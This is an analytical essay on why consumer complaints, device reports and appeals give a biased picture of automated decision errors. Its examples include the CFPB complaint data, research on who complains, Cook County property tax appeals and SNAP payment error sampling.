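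The codes describe products and problems, but no published field records the cause or whether software made the decision. For example, someone searching for victims of Bank of America's automated fraud filter could look for prepaid card complaints about rejected claims, but couldn't use the codes to distinguish the filter's rejections from those made by staff.

The database also doesn't show how many decisions each company's models made. CFPB's *Consumer Complaint Database* page advises readers to consider a company's size and market share, but neither provides that number. Suppose Bank A freezes 100,000 accounts and 500 people complain, while Bank B freezes 5,000 and 100 people complain. Bank A has five times as many complaints, but its complaint rate is 0.5%, compared with 2% at Bank B. Outsiders see only the complaints, not how many accounts each bank froze. Even the complaint rates wouldn't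 be error rates, partly because some groups of customers complain more readily than others.

### Searching narratives and predicting enforcement

Narratives can contain details that the codes leave out, so researchers can search them for words like "algorithm" or "automated". This finds people who suspect a model was involved, some of them wrongly, and misses people who write only that the bank locked their account for no reason. If 2,000 narratives concern automated decisions but only 200 mention automation, even software that recognizes every mention will miss 90% of the relevant cases. Researchers can measure how accurately the software recognizes mentions by reading a sample, but they need the companies' records to find out how many of the decisions were automated.

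Text analysis works better for questions that the text alone can answer. For example, the CFPB searched the credit bureaus' replies for identical or nearly identical wording, and separated out those used more than 1,000 times. This can reveal mass-produced replies without anyone checking whether each complaint was justified.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated how much complaint text people had written with AI. They compared word frequencies across the whole collection with those typical of human and AI writing. By late 2024, about 18% of the text appeared to be AI-assisted. The method estimates a share for the whole collection and doesn't identify which complaints were AI-assisted. Using a chatbot also doesn't make a complaint false, since it may help someone explain a real problem. Outside researchers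 can't easily extend these estimates without new public complaint narratives.

Complaints could also be used to predict which companies will face enforcement, but this is difficult, mainly because enforcement is rare. The CFPB sent complaints to more than 4,000 companies in 2025, and it has historically started between 8 and 56 enforcement cases a year. Suppose 40 of 4,000 companies will face a case. A model that flags 80% of them and 5% of the rest will flag 32 companies correctly and 198 incorrectly, so only 14% of its warnings will be right. The warnings might still help an investigator decide where to look first, but a warning would be weak evidence against any one company.

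Timing can make such a model look better than it is. Complaints about checking accounts spiked in early 2025 after the CFPB announced several enforcement matters. A model given complaints filed after an announcement would partly be detecting the publicity. To avoid this, researchers should use only complaints filed before the case became public, and ideally before people had heard about the investigation.

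Enforcement is also a poor substitute for ground truth, because it depends on the regulator's priorities. Since adopting new priorities in 2025 and 2026, the CFPB has started one enforcement case and dismissed or withdrawn 57% of its existing ones. A model trained on earlier years would now appear to produce almost nothing but false alarms, even if companies' behavior hadn't changed.

### Reports about AI medical devices

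The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar database for medical devices, called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and malfunctions that would probably cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily. As with consumer complaints, a report doesn't prove that the device was at fault.

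Reports about devices that contain AI often don't reveal whether the AI was involved. In *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues reviewed 429 reports. They judged 108 potentially related to AI, but another 148 didn't contain enough information to tell. The share potentially related to AI could therefore be from 25% to 60%.

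*A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined adverse-event data for about 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized from 2010 through 2023. It concluded that the reporting system was inadequate for assessing the devices' safety and effectiveness, citing missing information and categories that don't fit the ways AI fails. For example, a model can become less accurate because a hospital's patients differ from those in its training data, even though no part of the device has broken.

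Some failures are unlikely to produce a report. If a model and the radiologist both miss a tumor, the patient may learn of the cancer a year later without anyone connecting the delay to the software. Even if someone reports the error, the report won't include how many scans the model read correctly. MAUDE depends less on patients' persistence than the CFPB database does, because manufacturers are legally required to report, but a manufacturer still has to learn that something went wrong.

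### Complaints under the EU AI Act

Since August 2, 2026, Article 85 of the EU AI Act has let any person or organization with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, a national body that enforces it. The complainant doesn't have to be the person harmed, so a civil rights group that notices a pattern can complain without finding a victim willing to come forward.

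The authority must take complaints into account in its enforcement work, but Article 85 doesn't guarantee a new decision in the complainant's own case or create a public complaint database like the CFPB's. Counts of Article 85 complaints will measure suspected violations of the Act rather than model errors, because a wrong output isn't necessarily a breach. For example, a bank could follow every rule that applies to its credit model and still refuse a reliable borrower.

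### Finding failures nobody was looking for

A complaint database can still reveal a kind of failure that people hadn't thought to test for. Jacobs (2026), in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move*, describes reading CFPB narratives for reporting at ProPublica and finding that individual frustrations often pointed to larger trends. One detailed complaint about a frozen account might give a reporter or regulator reason to investigate. The coded fields can also reveal problems. In 2025, companies failed to respond on time to 31% of student loan complaints, compared with less than 1% of complaints overall. The gap deserves an explanation, though it doesn't show how many borrowers had a valid complaint.

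An investigator can then demand the information the database lacks. For the frozen checking accounts, the investigator would ask the bank which freezes its model triggered, how many there were, and what happened after staff reviewed them.

This depends on somebody following up. Common Dreams' *Report Outlines How Trump CFPB Gave 'Corporate Pardons' to Companies* (2026) describes a Guardian analysis that found that complaints surged while the administration almost entirely abandoned consumer protection lawsuits. Senator Elizabeth Warren has promised investigations once Democrats regain control of Congress. Reporters and state officials can also investigate, but since August the public has been able to see only the coded fields of new complaints.

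## Which people complain and which do not

Some groups report a much larger share of the errors they suffer than others do, so the people who complain to a regulator or appeal an insurer's denial aren't a random sample of the people harmed. In a complaint database, a model can therefore appear to make most of its mistakes on one group only because that group is more likely to complain.

### Naming, blaming and claiming

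*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat) describes three steps from a harm to a demand for redress. A person recognizes that something has hurt them (naming), holds another person or organization responsible (blaming), and asks them to put it right (claiming).

Suppose an insurer charges a driver $200 too much because its model used the wrong mileage. To get a correction, she has to realize that the price is too high, suspect the insurer instead of her own driving record, and then complain. Noticing a model's error can be the hardest of these steps, because the driver never sees the price she should have been offered.

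Miller and Sarat (1981), in *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes*, measured what happens after people have blamed someone. In January 1980, their survey team phoned about 5,000 households in five US court districts and asked about problems from the past three years, generally worth at least $1,000. About 40% of households had at least one. The table shows what happened to every 1,000 such problems:

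| Stage | All problems | Accidents and injuries | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| The household blames someone | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| It asks for redress | 718 | 857 | 294 |
| The other side refuses or resists | 449 | 201 | 216 |
| A lawyer gets involved | 103 | 116 | 29 |
| The case goes to court | 50 | 38 | 8 |

Some cases drop out of the table because the other side paid, not because someone gave up. Accident cases fall from 857 to 201 because the other side, often an insurance company, usually agrees to pay without much resistance.

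Most discrimination cases end earlier, because seven in ten households never asked for redress. Another 26.6% complained without asking for anything. Of those who did ask, 58% got nothing. Miller and Sarat suggest that someone refused a job or a home may find it more urgent to keep looking than to fight, and that people who do fight can get a reputation as troublemakers.

After adjustment for the type of problem and other factors, households with incomes above $30,000 were about 20 percentage points more likely to make a claim than those with incomes below $10,000. Black households were about 24 points less likely than white households to make a claim over a consumer problem, but about 17 points more likely to make one over discrimination.

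Income, education and the other household characteristics still predicted very little by themselves. They reduced errors in predicting who would make a claim by 1.9%. Adding the type of problem, the type of opponent and people's earlier experience of disputes and lawyers raised the reduction to 24%. Complaint records will therefore under-represent some kinds of error as well as some kinds of people.

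The survey also can't record injuries that nobody noticed, as Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981) point out in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*. If 1,000 drivers overpay because of the mileage error and 900 never realize it, a survey like this one would miss those 900.

### Why people with the same problem respond differently

People are much more likely to complain when they lose more money. In fraud cases that the economist Devesh Raval studied, one company took roughly $40 to $90 from each victim and drew 0.35 complaints per 1,000 victims. Another, which sold a worthless business opportunity for about $2,800, drew 144 per 1,000. Losing $90 also matters more to someone who needs it for rent, though that person may have less time to try to get it back. Someone working two shifts can't wait on hold for an hour as easily as a retired person can.

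Many people need help to object. Consumers' losses are usually too small to justify hiring a lawyer, and Littwin (2016) adds that low-income and even middle-income consumers may be unable to afford one. A clinic may employ someone to appeal insurance denials for its patients, but patients at an overstretched clinic may have to appeal on their own.

Patients and providers appealed Medicare Advantage denials for long-term care hospitals at twice the rate they did for skilled nursing. The higher price of long-term care hospitals and help with appeals may both explain the difference. The public figures don't show whether poorer patients or those who speak little English appeal less often.

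Fear can stop people from complaining even when they know what went wrong. An undocumented immigrant may avoid any government form, and a warehouse worker may not want to challenge a productivity score in front of the manager who assigns shifts. Rank probably has a similar effect on overrides. A senior doctor can reject a model's advice at little risk, but a trainee may follow advice they doubt if the head of the department chose the software. The override log would then over-represent the errors that senior staff come across.

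A public database of fraud complaints mostly contains reports from the small share of victims who complain to a government agency or the Better Business Bureau (BBB), a private nonprofit. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) found that victims told someone beyond family and friends in about 45% of cases. But *Amplifying Consumers’ Voice* (Grosz and Raval, 2024) notes that only about 5% of victims say they complained to a government agency or the BBB.

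### Comparing fraud victims with the people who complain

To measure reporting rates, a researcher needs a list of everyone harmed, including those who did not complain. *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2018) uses such lists from nine law enforcement cases against companies accused of cheating consumers. The companies' customer records showed where the victims lived. The paper compares those records with complaints about the same companies in Consumer Sentinel, a database that collects reports from government agencies, the Better Business Bureau and others.

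For each ZIP code, the study compares the number of complaints with the number of victims. The table shows how complaints per victim change with one characteristic of the area while the others stay the same:

| Change in the ZIP code | Change in complaints per victim |
|---|---|
| Black share of residents rises from 0% to 100% | −61% |
| Hispanic share rises from 0% to 100% | −43% |
| Median household income doubles | +31% |
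| Share of college graduates rises from 0% to 100% | +10% (could be chance) |

Few areas differ by 100 percentage points. In Raval's model, each point multiplies complaints per victim by the same factor, so a 50-point difference in the Black share would mean about 38% fewer complaints per victim (1 − √0.39). The fall was statistically significant in six of the nine cases for Black areas and in five for Hispanic areas, so the overall pattern doesn't come from one unusual company.

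Raval then tested several explanations for the gap, including that victims in Black and Hispanic areas complained less because they didn't know about the fraud or where to report it. If that were true, the gap should shrink when people lose thousands of dollars, because they have a strong reason to find out. The gap shrank from 76% to 47% for Hispanic areas but grew from 52% to 80% for Black areas. Raval concludes that a lack of information isn't the explanation.

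That test is weaker than it looks, because the large losses all came from business opportunities and business coaching. Raval later noted that victims of pyramid schemes may blame their own lack of ability, and someone who paid $2,000 for coaching and then failed in business could easily make the same mistake. In Felstiner and colleagues' terms, that person would have named the loss but blamed themselves for it.

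Mistrust of government doesn't explain the gap well either, because the gap also appears in complaints to the BBB. For Black areas, it was 51% in those complaints and 82% in complaints to government agencies. In the case with the most balanced mix of the two, the figures were 63% and 70%. Mistrust might explain part of the gap in Black areas, but a large gap remains without it.

Raval found that the Hispanic gap in complaints was smaller in areas where more people speak a language other than English, though the estimates are imprecise. Language barriers would be expected to have the opposite effect. But areas with many Spanish speakers might also have more local groups that can help in Spanish, so language could still be an obstacle for people without such help.

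Raval favors lower trust in other people and in society as the explanation. In a national survey, 39% of white respondents said that most people can be trusted, compared with 16% of Black and 17% of Hispanic respondents. Raval reaches this explanation largely by eliminating others, and the data describe neighborhoods, not individuals. The finding that victims in these areas complain less is much better supported than any reason for it. That finding comes from fraud cases, so applying it to errors by a bank's or insurer's model is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

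### When disadvantaged groups complain more

Other figures seem to contradict Raval's result. The CFPB's *Complaint Bulletin* (2021) reports that predominantly minority counties submitted more complaints per person in 2020. The CFPB's later analysis of smaller areas, *Consumer Complaint Submission Patterns Vary by Demographic Characteristics of Census Tract*, found that lower-income and predominantly Black and Hispanic communities filed more complaints per resident about credit reports and overdue loans. Richer and predominantly white communities filed more about taking out loans.

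These figures count complaints per resident, while Raval's main result is about complaints per victim. The two measures are related:

**complaints per resident = victims per resident × complaints per victim**

A group can complain more than average and still under-report. One of the nine companies, Platinum, charged people who had applied for payday loans. Residents of majority-Black ZIP codes were 2.85 times as likely as the national average to be victims, but they filed only 1.42 times as many complaints per person. They therefore filed about half as many complaints per victim as the national average.

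The same thing happens on a larger scale. In 2015, almost entirely Black areas had 30 to 40% more fraud complaints per person than areas with no Black residents. After adjusting for different reporting rates, Raval estimated that residents of the almost entirely Black areas were about 3.5 times as likely to be victims. Almost entirely Hispanic areas had about half as many complaints per person as areas with no Hispanic residents, but their estimated victim rate was 10% higher. These estimates assume that the nine cases are typical of fraud in general.

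Results also depend on which organization receives the complaints. *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?* (Raval, 2019) analyzed 7.1 million complaints from 2014 to 2018 and found that heavily Black areas and areas with many graduates stood out much more in complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) than in the whole database. This is partly because the CFPB handles financial products, which account for many of the complaints from Black areas.

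Some people go to a regulator only after the company has refused to help. If a bank quickly refunds its wealthy customers and ignores poorer ones, the poorer customers could file more complaints with the CFPB even if both groups suffered the same number of errors and were equally willing to object. Complaints per resident therefore can't show whether a group suffered more errors or was refused help more often.

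### Who gets money back

A company that counts only successful complaints adds another distortion, because success rates can differ between groups. Haendler and Heimer (2021), in *The Financial Restitution Gap in Consumer Finance*, studied complaints to the CFPB from January 2014 to March 2020. About 5% ended with the company paying the consumer. The rate was 4.21% for complaints from the poorest fifth of areas and 6.26% for the richest fifth. It was 3.95% in areas where the Black share of residents was highest and 5.92% where it was lowest.

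Haendler and Heimer also report that poor and rich areas filed equal shares of the complaints. This is weak evidence that people in both are equally likely to report a problem, because the paper describes sorting the complaints themselves into fifths, which would put about 20% in each group regardless of who files more. Even if the areas did file equal numbers of complaints, more people in one than the other could have had something to complain about.

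The gap in payments hardly existed under the Obama administration and grew under the first Trump administration. Haendler and Heimer think companies expected a friendlier regulator and became less generous, especially to customers who brought in less revenue. They couldn't directly test the part about revenue, but differences in products or in how well people wrote their complaints didn't seem to explain the gap.

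Haendler and Heimer's later paper, *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services* (2025), more strongly suggests that outcomes depend on how people complain. Using confidential CFPB data on nearly two million complaints, they found that people with more income and education were more likely to ask explicitly for a refund, allege fraud and attach documents. Their earlier paper found no difference in refund requests, but they could search only the 39% of complaints with public narratives. If the newer result is right, two customers charged the same wrongful fee can get different outcomes because one attached a bank statement.

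### How fixing the most reported errors can widen a gap

Suppose a bank's fraud model makes 500 errors in each of two groups of 10,000 customers. In Group A, it mostly makes the error of blocking cards when people travel. In Group B, it mostly makes the error of blocking transfers to relatives abroad. Customers in Group A report 20% of the errors affecting them, while customers in Group B report 4%.

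The database contains 100 complaints about travel and 20 about transfers. The team responsible for the model has time to fix one problem, so it works on travel and eliminates 80% of the errors there.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before the fix | 500 | 500 |
| Complaints before the fix | 100 | 20 |
| Errors after the fix | 100 | 500 |
| Complaints after the fix | 20 | 20 |

Both groups started with an error rate of 5%. The fix cut Group A's rate to 1% and left Group B's unchanged. Group A used to file 100 complaints to Group B's 20, but now each files 20. A manager who uses complaints to check whether the model treats people equally would wrongly conclude that the fix had made it fairer.

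Group B can also end up worse off. If the bank moves staff from checking blocked transfers to checking blocked cards, errors on transfers may rise. Customers who complained and saw no change may also stop complaining. Miller and Sarat found that people who had faced discrimination before were about 18 points less likely to make a claim the next time, although for consumer problems, earlier experience made a claim more likely. If Group B's reporting rate fell from 4% to 2%, the database would show 10 complaints, and transfers would look like an even lower priority.

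Counting only complaints that lead to a refund would make the original imbalance larger. At the payment rates for the richest and poorest areas in Haendler and Heimer's first study, the ratio would rise from 5:1 to about 7:1.

Unequal reporting does less damage when the groups' errors have the same cause. If an outdated list of merchants had caused all 1,000 errors, Group A's complaints would lead the team to the list, and correcting it would help both groups equally. The team should therefore check whether the groups' errors have different causes before ranking problems by the number of complaints.

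### What outreach, easier filing and automatic review change

Making it easier to complain increases the number of complaints but doesn't necessarily make them more representative. In October 2020, the FTC redesigned its website for reporting fraud, cutting the process from seven steps to two and letting people tell their story first. Grosz and Raval compared daily complaints just before and after the change and found a 28% increase. The number of visitors didn't rise, so the increase came from more people finishing the form.

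Complaints rose by 31% among white consumers, 27% among Black consumers and 24% among Latino consumers, with race and ethnicity inferred from names. The redesign therefore didn't close the racial gap. If reports from both groups in the bank example rose by 28%, the database would contain 128 complaints from one group and about 26 from the other, still a ratio of five to one.

The new form may have reached people who had found the old one difficult, since complaints became 36% shorter and easier to read, and a somewhat larger share came from ZIP codes where victims tend not to complain. However, more people filled in their ZIP code after the redesign, which could account for part of that larger share.

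Less evidence supports outreach. When the FTC announced a campaign in March 2021 to encourage reports from lower-income communities, online complaints rose by a statistically insignificant 4%. That figure measures only the effect of the announcement, and months of work with local groups could achieve more. If Raval is right about social trust, people will need some reason to believe that complaining helps, as well as knowing where to do it. A bank could start by telling Group B's customers what it changed because of their complaints.

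People who do complain may need help making their case. Haendler and Heimer found that when the CFPB reviewed companies' responses and pointed out deficiencies, payments increased, but mostly for better-off consumers. In an interview summarized in Ballard Spahr's *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services* (2025), they suggest flagging badly written but possibly valid complaints for extra review. Such review matters more if an easier form brings in shorter, less detailed complaints.

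A team that knew the reporting rates could also correct the counts, by dividing 100 by 20% and 20 by 4% to get 500 errors in each group. Teams usually don't know these rates, although some city services' rates can be estimated from duplicate reports of the same incident. Raval's estimates imply that a fraud complaint from a typical majority-Black ZIP code should count about twice as much as one from the median ZIP code. Weighting corrects the total but can't recover details that nobody reported. If all 20 of Group B's complaints are about transfers, weighting them won't reveal a second fault that its customers never mentioned.

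Automatic review doesn't depend on anyone objecting. If the bank checked 1,000 random customers from each group, it would expect to find about 50 errors in each, and the team would have no reason to put travel first. Once the bank confirms a fault, it can also search its records for everyone affected. Twenty complaints about blocked transfers could then lead to corrections for all 500 customers, including the 480 who didn't complain.

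The automatic outside review in Medicare Advantage helps patients who are too ill or discouraged to appeal a second time, but somebody still has to file the first appeal.

Reviewers can't always find the error in the organization's own records. A bank's records may not show whether a blocked transfer was going to a customer's sister or to a scammer. The bank can ask the customer, and if it asks everyone in a random sample, it will hear from some people who would never have complained. It should then compare response rates between groups of customers, because people who don't trust the bank enough to complain may not answer its questions either.

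## Errors that benefit the affected person

When a model's errors harm a group of people, at least a few of them complain, but errors that benefit the person the decision is about may produce no complaints at all. A family that gets $100 a month too much in food assistance has the payslips that would reveal the mistake, but would lose the extra money by reporting it.

### Why nobody objects

The person best placed to notice a favorable error usually has no reason to report it. This is true of many kinds of decision:

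| Decision | Adverse error | Favorable error | What might reveal the favorable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan application | Refusing someone who would have repaid | Approving someone who can't repay | Missed payments |
| Benefit payment | Paying too little | Paying too much | A review of the case |
| Defendant's risk score | Too high | Too low | Sometimes a new arrest |
| Property tax valuation | Too high | Too low | The price when the property sells |

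Suppose a model underpays 50 of 1,000 households and overpays another 50. If 20% of the underpaid households appeal and none of the overpaid ones do, the agency records ten errors, all underpayments. It would record the same ten if the model overpaid 300 households instead of 50. If the model overpaid every household, an agency that relied only on appeals might find no errors.

Lenders can detect some wrongful approvals from repayment data, because people approved by mistake don't complain but may stop paying. People wrongly refused never appear in that data, though they may complain. A benefits agency has no equivalent of a missed payment, so an overpayment can continue undetected for years.

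### Errors that only seem favorable at first

Some of these errors harm the person later. A borrower may welcome a car loan, then lose the car and their good credit record when they can't keep up the payments. They might complain at that point that the lender should never have approved them. But the complaint comes long after the decision, and a default doesn't prove that the approval was wrong, since the borrower may have lost a job in the meantime.

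A missed illness harms the patient from the start, though the patient may be relieved to hear that the scan was clear. Nobody objects at the time because nobody knows about the error, and clinicians have no alert to override.

Households in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income Americans buy food, usually have to repay an overpayment even if the agency caused it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). States can collect by cutting future benefits. However, AEI's *Why Congress Shouldn't Change SNAP's New Payment Error Approach* (2026), an opinion piece from a conservative think tank, cites research suggesting that agencies eventually recover less than 20% of overpayments. Households therefore keep most of the money, and reporting an overpayment would usually leave them worse off.

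### How a model values a home

Property tax is a good case for studying favorable errors because a home's valuation can later be checked against its sale price. In much of the US, a local official called an assessor estimates what each property is worth, which determines the owner's share of local taxes. The assessor has to estimate because a home's market value is visible only when it sells, which is rare (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, *Misvaluations in local property tax assessments*).

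The Assessor's Office in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, uses predictive models to help set the value of every home. It estimates the values together rather than one by one, using sales data and property characteristics, and includes homes that haven't sold in decades. An estimate can be wrong if the office's records list a bathroom that doesn't exist, or if the model misses something buyers care about, such as a noisy road.

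The Cook County Assessor's Office reassesses a third of the county each year. Owners who think it has overvalued their property can appeal to the office and to the separate Cook County Board of Review. An owner whose $200,000 home is valued at $180,000 has good reason not to report the error.

An appeal also affects other people's taxes. Illinois requires school districts and other local bodies to set their budgets before the assessor values the properties, according to The Real Deal's *Commercial property tax appeals cost Cook County homeowners $2B* (2025). The total tax is therefore mostly fixed, so if one owner's assessment falls, the others pay more.

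### An example with 1,000 homes

Suppose a town has 1,000 homes, each worth $200,000. The assessor's model values half of them 10% too high, at $220,000, and half 10% too low, at $180,000. The average assessment is right. Then 30% of the over-assessed owners appeal, and the town corrects their assessments to $200,000.

Those 150 reductions of $20,000 remove $3 million from the total, so the average assessment falls from $200,000 to $197,000. The town now has a record of 150 errors, all of them over-assessments. An official relying on that record would conclude that the model values homes too highly. In fact, the model was equally wrong in both directions, and the reductions have left assessments too low on average.

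If the town has to raise $2 million, each owner should pay $2,000. The tax rate has to rise from 1% to about 1.015% to make up for the reductions:

| Owners | Number | Assessment after appeals | Tax without appeals | Tax after appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-assessed, didn't appeal | 350 | $220,000 | $2,200 | $2,234 |
| Over-assessed, appealed and won | 150 | $200,000 | $2,200 | $2,030 |
| Under-assessed | 500 | $180,000 | $1,800 | $1,827 |

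The appeals reduced the number of wrong assessments from 1,000 to 850. But the 350 over-assessed owners who didn't appeal now pay $234 too much, up from $200. Owners who won their appeals still pay $30 more than they should, because 500 of their neighbors remain under-assessed.

The example assumes that only over-assessed owners win. An owner under-assessed at $180,000 might also appeal, cite a few cheap sales nearby, and get a reduction. The town would then record an error in the owner's favor as an error against the owner, and the reduction would make the error larger.

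### Who appeals in Cook County, and who pays

In *A Broken Property Tax Appeals System*, Pappas (2025), the county's treasurer, estimated what tax bills would have been without appeals. From 2021 to 2023, businesses won nearly $25.5 billion in reductions to their valuations and homeowners won $2.8 billion. Without appeals, businesses would have paid about $3.3 billion more in tax. Homeowners paid $1.9 billion more because of the appeals, an increase of 6.9%, and the other $1.4 billion, which would have gone to special taxing districts, was not billed.

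The extra cost fell most heavily on homeowners in poorer areas, who rarely appealed:

| Median household income in the area | Homeowners who appealed |
|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 11% |
| $50,000–$74,999 | 19% |
| $75,000–$99,999 | 25% |
| $100,000–$149,999 | 35% |
| $150,000 or more | 46% |

Appeals raised tax bills by almost 9.8% in the poorest areas and 5.2% in the richest. Homeowners in predominantly white neighborhoods appealed 35.5% of the time, compared with 10.9% in Black neighborhoods and 14.1% in Latino ones.

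*Who Appealed, Who Didn't and What Happened to Tax Bills?* (Pappas, 2025), a fact sheet for the same study, gives an appeal rate of 42% for all homeowners and 75% for businesses in the years when their properties were reassessed. An overall homeowner rate of 42% seems too high when the rates by area range from 11% to 46%, so the two documents probably count appeals or homes differently. This shouldn't change the conclusion, because the gap between rich and poor areas is so large.

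These appeal rates look odd next to research on where assessments are too high. *The Assessment Gap* (Avenancio-León and Howard, 2022) found that Black and Hispanic residents across the US face a 10–13% higher property tax burden for the same public services. Just over half of this gap arises between neighborhoods, because assessments respond less than market prices to neighborhood characteristics. Homes in less desirable areas therefore tend to be over-assessed, and those in more desirable areas under-assessed.

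If Cook County followed that national pattern, the most over-assessed areas would have had the fewest appeals, and a map of successful appeals would misrepresent where the model overvalues homes. But the county has changed its model since the years Avenancio-León and Howard studied, so the pattern may be weaker there now.

Avenancio-León and Howard also used Cook County appeals from 2002 to 2015 to compare homeowners in the same small area in the same year. On average, 14.6% of homeowners appealed each year, 67.4% of those won, and winners got a 12% reduction. Compared with their neighbors, Black homeowners were about 1 percentage point less likely to appeal and 2.2 percentage points less likely to win, and their reductions were about half a percentage point smaller.

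Each of these differences is small, but together they widened the assessment gap by about 0.2 percentage points a year. Over the 14 years that a typical owner stays, this would add up to 2.8 points, roughly half of the gap between Black and white homeowners within neighborhoods. Avenancio-León and Howard describe this as a rough calculation. It probably overstates the effect if each reassessment starts from the model's new estimate, because earlier reductions would then expire instead of accumulating.

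### Were the reductions corrections?

The businesses' reductions could mean that the Assessor's Office had overvalued commercial property, or that the Board of Review was too generous. The board granted more than two thirds of the reductions, at a time when the office had sharply raised its initial values for businesses. The office blames the board. Its publication *Cook County Homeowners Saved $1.9 Billion Under Fritz Kaegi's Reforms* cites a county study suggesting that commercial properties are under-assessed after appeals. If so, many successful appeals created errors in the businesses' favor. The office isn't a neutral party, but an independent analyst could test its claim against sale prices.

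In August 2026 the Cook County Assessor's Office announced that the board's decisions had shifted less of the burden in the northern suburbs' 2025 reassessment than in earlier ones (*North Suburban Homeowners See Slower Burden Shift in 2025 Reassessment*, 2026). The office thinks this may be partly because it and the board agreed more on commercial values. They could have agreed on better values or on values that were still wrong, so these latest figures don't settle the question.

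Sale prices can reveal errors in both directions. If 100 of the 1,000 homes in the example sold before the appeals, about 50 would sell for less than their assessment and 50 for more. The Cook County Assessor's Office publishes this kind of evaluation of its own work, using measures developed by the International Association of Assessing Officers, according to its *How Residential Property Is Valued*. The evaluation should use sales the model wasn't trained on, since a model may fit the sales in its training data much better than it fits other homes. Homes that sell may also differ from those that don't, for example because their owners have just renovated them.

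### How SNAP counts errors in both directions

Food assistance has no sale price to check against, so the government reviews a sample of cases. States run SNAP, the food assistance program, and the federal government pays for the benefits. Each month, any household that receives benefits can be selected for review. State reviewers check about 50,000 cases a year by interviewing each household and verifying its circumstances through several sources. The US Department of Agriculture then rechecks about half of these cases, according to its *SNAP Quality Control*, and uses both sets of results to calculate each state's error rate.

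The payment error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments, divided by all benefits paid. If a state pays one family $100 too much and another $100 too little, its total spending is correct, but the rate includes $200 of errors.

In the 2025 fiscal year, SNAP's national payment error rate was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion (USDA, 2026). Overpayments made up 9.28% of benefits and underpayments 1.33% (Bergh and Rosenbaum, 2026, *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*). About seven of every eight dollars of error were overpayments, which households had little reason to complain about. An agency that relied on complaints could have discovered at most the underpayments, and might have concluded that SNAP was paying people too little.

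Complaints would also give a misleading comparison between states. These are three states' rates for the 2024 fiscal year, from USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025):

| State | Overpayments | Underpayments | Payment error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 5.30% | 0.84% | 6.14% |
| Kansas | 9.43% | 0.55% | 9.98% |
| Illinois | 10.64% | 0.93% | 11.56% |

If only underpayments were counted, Kansas would look the most accurate, and Illinois would look about as accurate as Iowa despite overpaying at twice Iowa's rate.

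These rates cover mistakes by households, caseworkers and software, so they aren't error rates for a model. But the same sampling method would work for a model, and the results can also help locate errors. Digital Government Hub's *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* (2026) analyzed the reviewed cases from 2017 to 2023 to find which factors predict a payment error.

AEI suggests that caseworkers may take more care to avoid underpayments because the harm to the family is immediate. Complaints could also contribute to the imbalance, because an underpaid family can get the mistake fixed before a reviewer looks at its file, while an overpayment is likely to continue.

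### What the SNAP error rate leaves out

The payment error rate's largest omission is eligible people whom a state wrongly rejected or removed, because the rate covers only households that receive benefits. A separate measure covers those mistakes, but Bergh and Rosenbaum point out that it carries no comparable penalties. SNAP's main error rate therefore captures favorable errors well but misses some of the worst adverse ones, which appeals can reveal.

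The rate also excludes small errors, with a threshold of $57 a month in fiscal year 2025. Some of the overpayments it counts didn't give households extra money. Since 2022, certain procedural mistakes have made a household's whole benefit count as an overpayment even if the amount was right, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *SNAP Includes Extensive Payment Accuracy System*.

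Reviewers can have an incentive to report the wrong result. *$10 Billion in Improper SNAP Payments Reflects the Program's Broken Incentive Structure*, from the opinion newsletter Debt Dispatch, reports that in 2014 USDA found problems with quality control at 42 of 53 state agencies, many of which had manipulated their reviews to report fewer errors. States now have much more at stake, because from October 2027 most of those with error rates of 6% or more will have to pay 5% to 15% of their benefit costs. The states with the highest rates get a delay, and the newsletter also reports whistleblowers' allegations that Maryland officials left errors uncorrected to keep the state's rate high enough to qualify for it. Selecting cases at random doesn't help much if reviewers want a particular result, which is a good reason for USDA's second check.

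### Who else might report a favorable error

Sometimes someone other than the beneficiary has a reason to object. Users can report harmful posts that a platform's filter missed, and cardholders can dispute fraudulent payments that a bank approved. A shop might report a rival for selling counterfeit goods that an online marketplace's software missed. Competitors may know the market well enough to recognize these errors, but they also gain from false reports, so someone needs to check their claims.

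Victims may come forward later, for instance after a released defendant with a low risk score robs someone. But the victim probably never sees the score, and one robbery doesn't prove the score was wrong, because some people with a correctly low score will reoffend. Most defendants whose scores are too low may never be arrested again, and those errors have no victim to report them.

Third parties are least useful for finding these errors when the cost is spread across many people. If a single home in the 1,000-home town were under-assessed by $20,000, its owner would save about $200 a year, and each of the others would pay about 20 cents more, too little for anyone to investigate a neighbor's assessment. In Cook County, it took an official with access to the whole county's tax records to show how much money was moving between owners.

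### Are favorable errors worth pursuing?

Many favorable errors should arguably be left alone. Reclaiming $30 from a poor family may cost more than that in staff time, and the family may have spent the money on food in good faith. Bergh and Rosenbaum note that state agencies were responsible for more than half of the overpaid dollars in the 2023 fiscal year, which makes it harder to justify asking families to pay.

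This is a strong reason not to reclaim every overpayment but a weak reason not to measure them, because small errors can add up. The Foundation for Government Accountability (2025), an advocacy group that wants stricter controls on SNAP, cites a GAO analysis of 2013 data in which errors below the reporting threshold made up 38% of misspent dollars. SNAP's rules generally require states to correct the errors their reviewers find, but a company auditing its own model could promise not to reclaim small amounts from the people in its sample. Those people might then be more willing to answer honestly.

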